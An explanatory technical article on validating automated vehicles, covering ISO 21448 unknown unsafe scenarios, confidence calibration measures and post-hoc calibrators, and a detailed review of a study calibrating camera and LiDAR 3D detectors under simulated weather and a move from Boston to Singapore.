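# Confidence calibration and the estimation of unknown unsafe scenarios in autonomous vehicle validation

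## Confidence, calibration and unknown unsafe scenarios: the basic ideas

Validating an automated vehicle means gathering evidence that it is safe enough for public roads. Two numbers matter a great deal. One is the confidence score, a value between 0 and 1 that the vehicle's software attaches to its outputs, for example 0.95 for "this is a pedestrian". The other is the engineers' estimate of the remaining risk from dangerous situations they have not identified. Both can be too optimistic. Machine learning researchers study the first error under the name "calibration". Safety engineers study the second, and their main reference is ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022.

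### Systems, domains and scenarios

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human performing the driving task. ISO 34501 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) uses the term only for Levels 3, 4 and 5 of the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system handles problems without a person's help, but only under certain conditions. At Level 5, it does so without that restriction.

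Those conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances the developers designed the system for. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) also includes the state of the system itself, such as the vehicle's speed and the reach of its sensors. A robotaxi's ODD might be the surface streets of one city, below 70 km/h, without snow.

The unit of analysis within the ODD is the scenario, a short stretch of driving described by its surroundings, its actors and how they move over time. The number of possible scenarios grows quickly. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, give the example of a vehicle that drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. In steps of 1 km/h, those speeds give 205 combinations. Ten more parameters (rain, light, clothing, parked cars and so on)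 with five settings each would bring the total to about two billion. No team can list that many scenarios, let alone drive them, so developers will always miss some.

### The four groups of ISO 21448

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor, a software bug or a short circuit. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is not good enough for the situation, a field known as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In one of the ISO examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway, even though the camera and brakes both work. In the standard's vocabulary, the weakness in the design is a "functional insufficiency", and the particular sign in a particular place that exposes it is the "triggering condition".

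The standard sorts scenarios by whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the resulting groups, or "areas", as follows:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

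Area 3 holds the unknown unsafe scenarios. Both labels are relative. A scenario is unsafe for a particular system, and the same road sign may not affect a competitor's car. It is unknown to a particular group of developers at a particular date. The road-sign scenario stays in Area 3 until somebody reports it, then moves to Area 2, and reaches Area 1 if a redesign fixes it. Scenarios can also move the other way, because a software change that fixes one may make a previously harmless one unsafe.

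*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises the standard's requirements for the two hazardous areas. Developers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known scenarios and, where necessary, modify the system until that risk is acceptable. They cannot evaluate unknown scenarios one by one, so they need statistical testing to show that the risk is low enough.

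People usually describe the aim as shrinking Area 3, as Birkemeyer and colleagues do. They object that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no method or metric for establishing how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. Reichenbächer and colleagues note the standard's caution that the size of an area in its diagram represents the number of scenarios, not the risk they pose. A team could therefore halve Area 3 while barely reducing the danger on the road.

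### Calibration and how to measure it

An ADS gets much of its information about its surroundings from neural networks that detect and classify objects. The classifier typically converts its raw outputs into one number for each possible class, with the numbers adding up to 1, and the largest becomes the confidence score. This calculation doesn't guarantee that a classification with a score of 0.95 has a 95% chance of being right.

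When it does mean that, the model is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain the idea with 100 predictions that each carry a score of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. In general, if $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ the truth and $\hat{p}$ the score, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

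If the left-hand side is smaller than $p$, the model is overconfident. *Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks* (2025) gives this definition and notes that researchers have no single accepted measure of calibration.

The most common one is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar score. For each bin $B_m$ one takes the difference between the average score, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of correct answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$. The ECE is the average of those differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

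$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 detections in clear weather and another 1,000 in fog. In each condition, 600 detections have a score of 0.95 and 400 have a score of 0.60.

| Score | Detections | Right in clear weather | Gap | Right in fog | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 558 (93%) | 0.02 | 480 (80%) | 0.15 |
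| 0.60 | 400 | 232 (58%) | 0.02 | 180 (45%) | 0.15 |

In clear weather the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.02. In fog it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.15. The scores are identical in both, so software that uses only the scores cannot detect the change. The upper row is the more worrying one. A score of 0.95 on 600 detections implies 30 mistakes. The detector makes 42 in clear weather, which is tolerably close, and 120 in fog.

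ECE has several limitations. It uses the absolute size of each gap, so it treats overconfidence and equal underconfidence alike, though they have very different consequences on the road. Because it is a weighted average, a badly calibrated bin with few detections barely affects it. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe a companion measure based only on the worst bin. A model can also have an ECE of zero even if its scores are useless for deciding which detections to doubt. The detector above would be perfectly calibrated in clear weather if it gave every object there a score of 0.79, its overall accuracy in those conditions. Object detectors need additional measures, partly because an object the detector misses has no score to check.

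Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small 5-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on a standard set of small photographs. The ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with an average score well above its accuracy, while LeNet's scores matched its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training still improves the objective by raising the network's confidence in those answers. They do not claim to have proved the cause, but ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider.

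They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen on a separate set of examples. This softens the confidence scores without changing the network's answers, and it worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets. But they assume that the training, adjustment and test examples all come from the same distribution. A correction fitted in clear weather may not hold in fog, because fog introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a model was trained or calibrated and the data it meets in use.

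The 2017 finding also does not hold for every modern network. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) showed that some later families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Engineers therefore have to measure a given detector's calibration under the conditions in which the car will drive, rather than infer it from the network's size or age.

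### The operational profile

How often the car meets those conditions also matters. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile. *Software Reliability Theory* defines it as the set of operations the software can execute, along with the probability of each. For a vehicle, it is the probability that each scenario occurs in real use.

The detector in the table shows why the mix of driving conditions matters even for a measure as simple as ECE. If one detection in ten happens in fog and the scores split as before, the pooled accuracies are 91.7% and 56.7%, and the ECE is 0.033, which looks acceptable. If half of all detections happen in fog, the same network has an ECE of 0.085. An engineer who pools a year of mostly clear driving would report the lower figure, which would be correct for that year but would understate the calibration error in a foggy week.

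Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, identifies two sources of uncertainty about when software will fail: which inputs would make it fail, and which inputs it will receive. In driving, Area 3 concerns the first and the operational profile concerns the second. Estimating risk requires both, so a car's risk can't be estimated without specifying where and how people use it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that test cases must be statistically representative of real use to predict reliability, and that results from one environment do not carry over to another.

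This requirement is hard to meet for cars. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that observations of traffic from fixed points are not representative enough and that the data must come from customers' own vehicles. Adding up separate frequencies does not work, because the conditions that trigger a problem are not independent of the scenarios in which the problem leads to harm. For instance, fog and early-morning commuting tend to occur together.

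### The estimation gap

With the profile in hand, the risk from unknown unsafe scenarios can take the form of a sum. Let $U$ be the set of those scenarios, $p_i$ the rate at which the car meets scenario $i$ per kilometre, and $c_i$ the average harm each time it does. Then

$$R_U = \sum_{i \in U} p_i\, c_i$$

Engineers cannot calculate $R_U$ directly because the members of $U$ are by definition unidentified, so they have to estimate it from indirect evidence. The estimation gap is the difference between their estimate and the actual value, and it is dangerous when the actual value is higher.

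The gap matters because a release decision rests on the estimate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how, under ISO 21448, developers first set acceptance criteria for the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) and then have to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets them. In practice they often turn such a criterion into a validation target, such as a distance to be driven without failure. The test result comes with a confidence level, say 95%, which describes the statistics of the test and is unrelated to the confidence scores computed inside the car. The process also includes monitoring the accuracy of the original estimate after release, which is sensible but can reveal errors only once the cars are on the road.

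### Number and probability

The sum also shows why the number of unknown scenarios is a poor guide to risk. Philip Koopman (2018), a specialist in automated vehicle safety, illustrated this with two hypothetical cars in slides for a NASA workshop. The first car has 100 possible unsafe "surprises", each occurring once per 100 million miles on average. The second has 100,000, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both cars therefore meet a surprise once every million miles on average, and they are equally dangerous for a passenger.

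Now each car drives a billion test miles, and engineers fix everything that goes wrong. The first car would encounter each of its surprises about ten times if they were left unfixed. If encounters are random and independent, the chance of missing any particular one is about $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000, so the engineers will probably remove them all. The second car also encounters about a thousand surprises, but nearly all of them are different. The engineers fix a thousand problems, and 99,000 remain. The average distance between surprises has only increased from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

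This is a heavy tail, which in this field means many rare events that together carry a large share of the probability. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that such a tail could defeat the simple approach of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. Whether real roads resemble the second car's case is an empirical question, and Koopman's slide on the subject put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

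Older evidence from ordinary software suggests that long tails do occur. Littlewood and Strigini report data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. One such fault is negligible, but a thousand of them would together cause a failure every five years on one machine and every few hours across a fleet of 10,000. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes what appear to be the same records, Edward Adams's analysis of IBM software from 1975 to 1980, but says that a third of the customers' *reports* concerned faults of that rarity. The distinction between number and probability matters here too, because faults that rare may make up a third of all faults and still cause very few failures, whereas they cause a great many if a third of the reports trace back to them. Ladkin concludes that statistical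 testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures.

Testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system under test. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times the running time had produced less than a fourfold improvement. Littlewood also observes that an engineer who has just fixed a fault does not know how much it contributed to the failure rate, so even after a successful repair, the amount of improvement is uncertain.

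### How overconfidence keeps a scenario unknown

A rare scenario may stay in Area 3 because no car has encountered it yet. If the software is overconfident, the scenario may also stay there because a car encounters it repeatedly without anyone noticing.

Guo and colleagues used a self-driving car to explain why confidence scores should be calibrated. If the detection network cannot say confidently whether there is an obstacle ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding to brake. The same reasoning applies to the fallback, in which the driver or the system either takes over the driving task or brings the vehicle to a condition of reduced risk, such as a stop. ISO 21448 defines a fallback as a response to a failure, or to the detection of an insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behaviour. In the SOTIF case nothing has failed, so a fallback occurs only if the insufficiency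 or behaviour is detected.

Suppose the detector from the table is used in a car that slows down and saves a recording whenever a score falls below 0.70. The car does this for 400 of every 1,000 detections in both clear weather and fog, but the number of mistakes that trigger no alarm rises from 42 in clear weather to 120 in fog. An engineer who only counts the recordings would not notice the change. One who checks them by hand would be more likely to, because the share of wrong detections among them rises from 42% to 55%, but this takes labour and a reason to look.

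Monitoring after release similarly depends on someone or something noticing a problem. Reichenbächer and colleagues list the scenarios an on-board recorder can capture under the standard: those that triggered an emergency reaction, made the driver take over unexpectedly, or ended in a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 car does not rely on a driver to notice problems. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, sees remote assistance as the "unlikely hero" of rare situations, provided the industry gets serious about how effective it is. But where the car itself has to request that assistance, it will not do so if it is overconfident.

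If engineers estimate the remaining risk from how often the fleet flags something new, overconfidence lowers the estimate by reducing the number of flags, while the actual risk stays the same. Overconfidence does not always hide a scenario, because a crash, a passenger complaint or a disagreement between camera and lidar can expose it whatever the confidence score was.

### Why the two errors are still distinct

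Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would not close the estimation gap, because much can still go wrong after the perception subsystem passes its list of objects to the software that plans the car's path. Examples in ISO 21448 include an incomplete specification that lets a car follow too closely and an uncommon road sign missing from the specification. People can also misuse a system, for instance by switching on a highway function in a city.

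Calibration also does not cover everything within perception. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, separate errors about an object's state (such as its speed), its class, and whether it exists. A score for "pedestrian" may be well calibrated while the car's estimate of the pedestrian's speed is wrong. Even with a calibrated detector and a sound planner, developers may have the wrong operational profile because their test fleet drove mostly in the dry season.

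A risk estimate can also be accurate when the camera network is overconfident. Suppose the car's radar and lidar catch most of the network's mistakes, and the developers estimate risk by driving the whole car over a representative set of roads and counting hazardous events, using an independent record of what was really there. This calculation does not use the network's confidence scores, so an inflated score of 0.95 does not bias the estimate.

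## A 3D object detector in rain, snow and a new city

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured how changing conditions affect a driving detector's confidence scores. They trained two detectors on ordinary city traffic, one using cameras and the other using LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They corrected the scores with standard methods, then tested the corrections in simulated fog, snow and darkness, and in a city absent from the training data. They also developed a correction that depends on how unfamiliar each detected object looks. This work matters for unknown unsafe scenarios because a car that uses its confidence scores to notice trouble needs them to be accurate in conditions it wasn't calibrated for.

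### Why networks are overconfident on unfamiliar input

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the correct answer. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, a score of 0.99 gives 0.010 and a score of 0.999 gives 0.001. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps raising the scores of correct answers. In one 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues trained, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the loss on those images rose, meaning that the network picked the right answer slightly more often but its probabilities got worse.

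Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in newer models, including a vision transformer and a fine-tuned language model. Calibration error reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. They also sorted small photographs by the network's confidence in each early in training. These early scores separated hard images from easy ones, but as training continued, the scores of the hard images rose until they nearly matched those of the easy ones.

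That accounts for overconfidence on images much like the training data. For inputs unlike it there is an older mathematical result. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw output for every class is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some value of $\alpha$ the scaled input stays in one region for good, where the raw output for class $k$ is

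$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k .$$

The gap between the leading class and the others therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the leading class's score tends to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for almost every $x$, under a mild condition on the network. Dividing all the raw outputs by a constant does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit.

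The theorem does not apply directly to a car's camera. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image lies infinitely far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues point out. Even so, nothing in the design of such a network makes its score fall as the input becomes less like the training data.

### Correcting the scores after training

The cheapest remedy leaves the network alone and converts its scores afterwards. Engineers fit the conversion, a post-hoc calibrator, on labelled examples that the network did not train on. The detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* turn each raw output $\ell$ into a score with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, and three calibrators are in common use for such scores:

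- Temperature scaling replaces $\sigma(\ell)$ with $\sigma(\ell/T)$ and has one adjustable number.
- Platt scaling uses $\sigma(a\ell + b)$ and has two.
- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score goes up, with as many steps as the data support. For the LiDAR detector it came to 330 parameters.

In the earlier example, a detector in fog is right 80% of the time at a score of 0.95 and 45% of the time at 0.60. A temperature of about 2.1 correctly lowers 0.95 to 0.80, but it lowers 0.60 only to 0.55. Dividing a positive raw output by a temperature keeps it positive, so the score stays above one half. Platt scaling with $a = 0.62$ and $b = -0.45$ corrects both scores. Isotonic regression also corrects both, using a step function with one step at 0.80 and another at 0.45.

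When the fog lifts, the accuracies return to 93% and 58%, and the fog correction makes both scores 13 points too low. A more flexible curve would not help, because its input scores are the same with and without fog.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) show in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* how much a change of conditions can matter. Their detector had a calibration error of 12.8% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Isotonic regression fitted on other COCO images cut the error to 1.3%. When they fitted it on a different photograph collection, the error on COCO was 14.2%, higher than with no correction.

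The flexibility of isotonic regression can also lead to overconfidence. If every calibration example on the top step of the staircase happens to be correct, isotonic regression gives that step a score of exactly 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) reports a comparison on 15 datasets, using a classifier that is not a neural network. By the paper's measure, the classifier showed risky overconfidence on 6 datasets before any correction, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression is good at reducing ECE, but it can do so while giving very high scores to some wrong answers.

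### Ensembles and dropout

Another family of methods compares several answers to the same input. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a random selection of its units on each run. Averaging the answers gives less extreme scores where they disagree, and one would expect more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

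In image classification this works fairly well. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 80 combinations of distortion type and intensity to test images. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low under slight distortion but much higher under severe distortion. Ensembles degraded least, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On that evidence, an ensemble would be the natural choice for a car, leaving aside the extra computation it needs.

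### The detectors and their test

Beemelmanns and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings with six camera views and LiDAR. It has ten object classes, from cars to traffic cones. Their camera detector is a version of PETR, a published design. Their LiDAR detector has the same structure but uses SECOND as its front end. Both output 3D boxes, each with a class, a score, and an estimate of how uncertain its position, size and direction are. The LiDAR model is more accurate, with a mean average precision of 55%, compared with 38% for the camera model.

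The team split the nuScenes validation recordings in order, fitted the calibrators on 40% and tested them on the remaining 60%. Most calibrators had a global version, which treats all detections alike, and a class-wise version, which has a separate curve for each of the ten classes.

*Query2Uncertainty* tests unfamiliar conditions on MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made by altering nuScenes recordings. It has ten corruptions, each at three severities: darkness, overexposure, motion blur, fog, snow, missing camera frames, thinned-out LiDAR points, fewer LiDAR beams, and sensors misaligned in time or in space. The three severities are visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 m for fog, and rates of 5, 35 and 70 mm an hour for snow. Rain is not among the ten, although a caption in *Query2Uncertainty* mentions heavy rain. The paper's published averages cover fewer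 than ten corruptions. They match the appendix's results for five corruptions with the camera (snow, fog, motion blur, overexposure and darkness) and six with the LiDAR.

### Three measures of error

Detection ECE (D-ECE) adapts the ordinary ECE to detectors. A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within 2 m of a matching real object's centre. With the $n$ detections in $B$ bins, as before, let $\bar{s}_b$ be the average score in bin $b$, $D_b$ the detections in it and $T_b$ the correct ones. Then

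$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|D_b|}{n} \left| \bar{s}_b - \frac{|T_b|}{|D_b|} \right| .$$

This treats a box 10 cm off and a box 1.9 m off as equally correct, which on a road they are not. The location-aware version (LaECE) replaces the share of correct detections with their average location quality. A correct detection $d_j$ metres from the true centre has quality $q_j = 1 - d_j/2$, and an incorrect one has quality 0:

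$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|D_b|}{n} \left| \bar{s}_b - \frac{1}{|D_b|} \sum_{j \in T_b} q_j \right| .$$

The two measures can disagree even on whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident. If a hundred detections with a score of 0.9 are all correct but half a metre off, the D-ECE gap is 0.10 (underconfident) and the location-aware gap is 0.15 (overconfident).

The miscalibration area (MCA) concerns the box itself. For each coordinate the detector gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which together imply an interval for any probability $p$. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, for instance, the true position should fall within 0.33 m of the predicted one in 90% of cases. Let $\hat{\pi}(p)$ be the share of correct detections whose true coordinate $y_i$ does fall inside, that is, for which $|y_i - \mu_i|/\sigma_i \le \Phi^{-1}(0.5 + p/2)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$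 is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The measure is the area between promised and actual coverage:

$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 \left| \hat{\pi}(p) - p \right| dp .$$

A perfect detector has an area of 0, and one whose intervals never contain the truth has an area of 0.5.

In all three, the team averaged over the ten classes with equal weight, so that cars would not outweigh bicycles. They also averaged over twelve confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. The evaluation discards any detection whose confidence is below the threshold.

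### What the corrections achieved

The table gives D-ECE in per cent. Its last two rows belong to the new method, density-aware calibration.

| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, familiar | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature, global | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Temperature, class-wise | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Platt, global | 7.8 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
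| Platt, class-wise | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Isotonic, global | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic, class-wise | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Density-aware isotonic, global | 7.2 | 10.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| Density-aware isotonic, class-wise | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

On familiar data, class-wise isotonic regression cuts the camera's error by about two thirds and the LiDAR's by almost nine tenths. Global calibrators reduce it far less, especially for the camera. Some of this difference arises because a global curve is fitted mainly to the most common classes, while the error measure weights all classes equally. Global calibrators would probably score better if the average were weighted by the number of detections.

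Ensembles and dropout, which had looked promising in image classification, did not help here. With six networks the camera's error was 9.1%, and with six dropout runs 9.5%, both slightly worse than no correction. Using twelve networks or twelve dropout runs brought no overall improvement. The ensemble also lowered the camera's mean average precision from 38% to 33%. Beemelmanns and colleagues blame the merging step. In image classification, every network scores the same classes, so the outputs are easy to average. Six detectors produce six sets of boxes, and the boxes that refer to the same object must be matched first. The clustering method they used tended to merge neighbouring objects, and nuScenes contains many traffic cones and barriers standing close together. The results are therefore evidence against one way of merging boxes in crowded scenes, and ensembles and dropout might work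 with a better one.

Two methods that build calibration into training did no better with the camera, at 9.3% and 9.6%. Kuzucu and colleagues had already found that carefully fitted post-hoc calibrators beat such methods on ordinary photographs.

Corruption raises the error in every row. *Query2Uncertainty* describes the calibration of ordinary post-hoc methods under corruption as "close to that of the uncalibrated model". That is a fair description of the camera's global calibrators, which remove only 6% to 8% of the uncorrected error, but their benefit was already small on familiar data, where they removed 8% to 13%. Class-wise isotonic regression still removes 43% of the camera's error under corruption, leaving an error of 7.4%, which is below the camera's uncorrected error in good conditions. With the LiDAR, the description does not hold even for the global calibrators, which remove about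 30%.

The location-aware measure supports the remark more strongly. Under corruption, class-wise isotonic regression reduces the camera's LaECE by only a sixth, from 29.1% to 24.3%. Even on familiar data, the LaECE is 22.9% with this method. Distance estimates from cameras are poor, and a score that equals the chance of being within 2 m will be too high as a measure of how well the box fits.

The correction only partly carries over to new conditions. Class-wise isotonic regression reduces the camera detector's calibration error to 3.0% in the conditions used to fit it, but only to about 7.5% in other conditions.

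### Density-aware calibration, step by step

Since the score alone cannot distinguish fog from clear air, Beemelmanns and colleagues added a second input that measures how much each detected object resembles the training data. The idea comes from image classification. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network has little basis for confidence about an image if few training images are near it in the network's internal representation. They lowered the network's confidence in such images, measuring nearness by the distance to a nearby training example. On corrupted images, compared with temperature scaling, this reduced one network's calibration error from 11.5% to 6.5%, but another's only from 8.80% to 8.77%.

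The resemblance is convenient to measure in the 3D detectors. Each detector uses 900 queries, which are vectors of 256 numbers that the network refines layer by layer until each query describes one candidate object. The method works as follows.

1. Run the trained detector on its training data and keep the final queries that correspond to correctly detected objects.
2. For each class, fit a model of how those queries are distributed. The team used normalising flows, networks that reshape a simple bell curve into a complicated distribution whose density one can compute at any point.
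3. For a new query $z$, compute its density $q_c(z)$ under each class's model and combine them using the class frequencies $\omega_c$, so that $q(z) = \sum_c \omega_c\, q_c(z)$.
4. Rescale the logarithm of $q(z)$ to lie between 0 and 1, cutting off the extreme 0.1% at each end. Then subtract the mean for the calibration set and divide by its standard deviation. The result, $z_{\text{dens}}$, is strongly negative for a query unlike the training objects.
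5. Feed $z_{\text{dens}}$ into the calibrator along with the score.

For temperature scaling, the last step means a separate temperature for each detection:

$$T(z) = T \left[ 1 + \gamma \tanh\!\left( s_T\, z_{\text{dens}}(z) \right) \right].$$

Here $s_T$ is a fitted number and $\gamma$ is a limit, which the team set at 0.2 for the scores, so the temperature can change by at most 20%. With a base temperature of 2, a raw score of 0.95 falls to between 0.77 and 0.86, however unusual the object is. The limit prevents extreme corrections, but an object unlike anything in training can still keep a fairly high score.

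For isotonic regression, the team instead combined the score $p$ and the density into one number, $u = w_s\, p + w_d\, z_{\text{dens}} + b$, and fitted the staircase to $u$. They fitted all the weights on ordinary nuScenes recordings. This makes the test fair, because no corrupted data went into fitting the calibrator. But the weight on density therefore comes from familiar scenes, where density varies for reasons that may have little to do with fog.

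The gain under corruption is small. Class-wise isotonic regression goes from 7.45% to 7.21% with the camera and from 7.08% to 6.90% with the LiDAR. With a simpler density model in place of the flows, the camera's figure is 7.43%, practically the same as without density. The results for separate corruptions are less reassuring than the averages:

| Corruption | Camera, isotonic | Camera, density-aware | LiDAR, isotonic | LiDAR, density-aware |
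|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Overexposure | 9.1 | 8.7 | – | – |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Fewer LiDAR beams | – | – | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Fewer LiDAR points | – | – | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Spatial misalignment | – | – | 11.0 | 9.3 |

In fog, the density-aware version is worse than plain isotonic regression for both detectors. In snow, it helps the camera slightly and hurts the LiDAR. The camera's average gain comes from darkness alone, and without that row the density-aware version would be slightly worse than isotonic regression. The claim that density helps under distribution shift is true of the average over these corruptions, but that average doesn't show that density helps in bad weather.

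The density-aware version does better on the location-aware measure. It lowers the camera's figure in all five corruptions by 1.5 to 3 points, for example from 23.8% to 21.8% in fog. It also improves the position intervals in snow, where the LiDAR's miscalibration area for box positions falls from 4.5% with class-wise temperature scaling to 2.2%. When the sensors are misaligned, however, that area rises from 7.6% to 8.9%.

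Density also helps the LiDAR's global isotonic calibrator on familiar data, cutting the error from 9.9% to 5.2%. That data hasn't shifted, so density must carry information about something other than shift. It may partly reveal an object's class, which a global calibrator otherwise ignores. It may also help to pick out false detections, because the team built the density model only from queries that had matched real objects. Either would explain why density adds so little once each class has its own curve.

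### From Boston to Singapore

Density-aware calibration helped most clearly when the city changed. The team trained and calibrated the camera detector on the Boston scenes in nuScenes and tested it on the Singapore ones. D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with class-wise isotonic regression and 3.6% with the density-aware version, a further reduction of 29%. The density-aware version also lowered the location-aware error, from 24.7% with plain isotonic regression to 21.8%. Density made little difference for box positions, where the miscalibration area was 10.1% without correction, 8.6% with temperature scaling and 8.4% with density added.

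This shift is real, so the result is more persuasive than one from simulated snow, but it covers only one pair of cities and one detector. The published comparison has no figure for the same detector on new Boston scenes, so it doesn't show how much of the original 10.1% was due to the move. Still, the result favours the new method, and a company expanding its robotaxi service would find it more relevant than the average over corruptions.

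### Missed objects, rare cases, bins and thresholds

Every formula above includes only detections, so a detector that misses half the pedestrians in fog can still have a D-ECE of zero. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) attributes the problem to counting only true and false positives, which leaves out everything the network assigned to the background. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) lists ignoring missed objects among the structural drawbacks of the usual detector evaluation.

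Kuzucu and colleagues recommend reporting calibration together with an accuracy measure that does count misses, the localisation-recall-precision error:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{\text{FP}} + N_{\text{FN}} + \sum_{\text{TP}} E_{\text{loc}}}{N_{\text{FP}} + N_{\text{FN}} + N_{\text{TP}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{FP}}$, $N_{\text{FN}}$ and $N_{\text{TP}}$ are the numbers of false detections, missed objects and correct detections, and $E_{\text{loc}}$ is the position error of a correct detection on a scale from 0 to 1. If a detector finds 80 of 100 objects with an average position error of 0.2 and adds 10 false detections, its LRP error is 0.42. If it finds only 60, the error rises to 0.56, regardless of its confidence scores. *Query2Uncertainty* reports detection accuracy on familiar data, but for corrupted data it reports only calibration errors, which don't show how many objects the detectors missed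 in fog. According to Hoss and colleagues, the draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, required false negative and false positive rates as evidence that perception performs acceptably.

The miscalibration area has a similar limitation. It uses only correct detections, and a box more than 2 m from its object counts as incorrect. This measure of position uncertainty therefore excludes the largest position errors.

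Rare cases that do appear in the data also have little effect on an average. If 50 of 10,000 pedestrian detections were people in advertisements on the backs of buses, each wrongly detected with a score of 0.95, they would add at most 0.48 percentage points to the D-ECE for pedestrians and less than 0.05 to the average over ten classes. Yet a car that brakes hard for each of them has a serious problem. The average also weights all corruptions and severities equally, although no real place has fog with 50 m visibility as often as fog with 300 m. The 7.2% therefore describes the benchmark, and a figure for a given city would need that city's operational profile.

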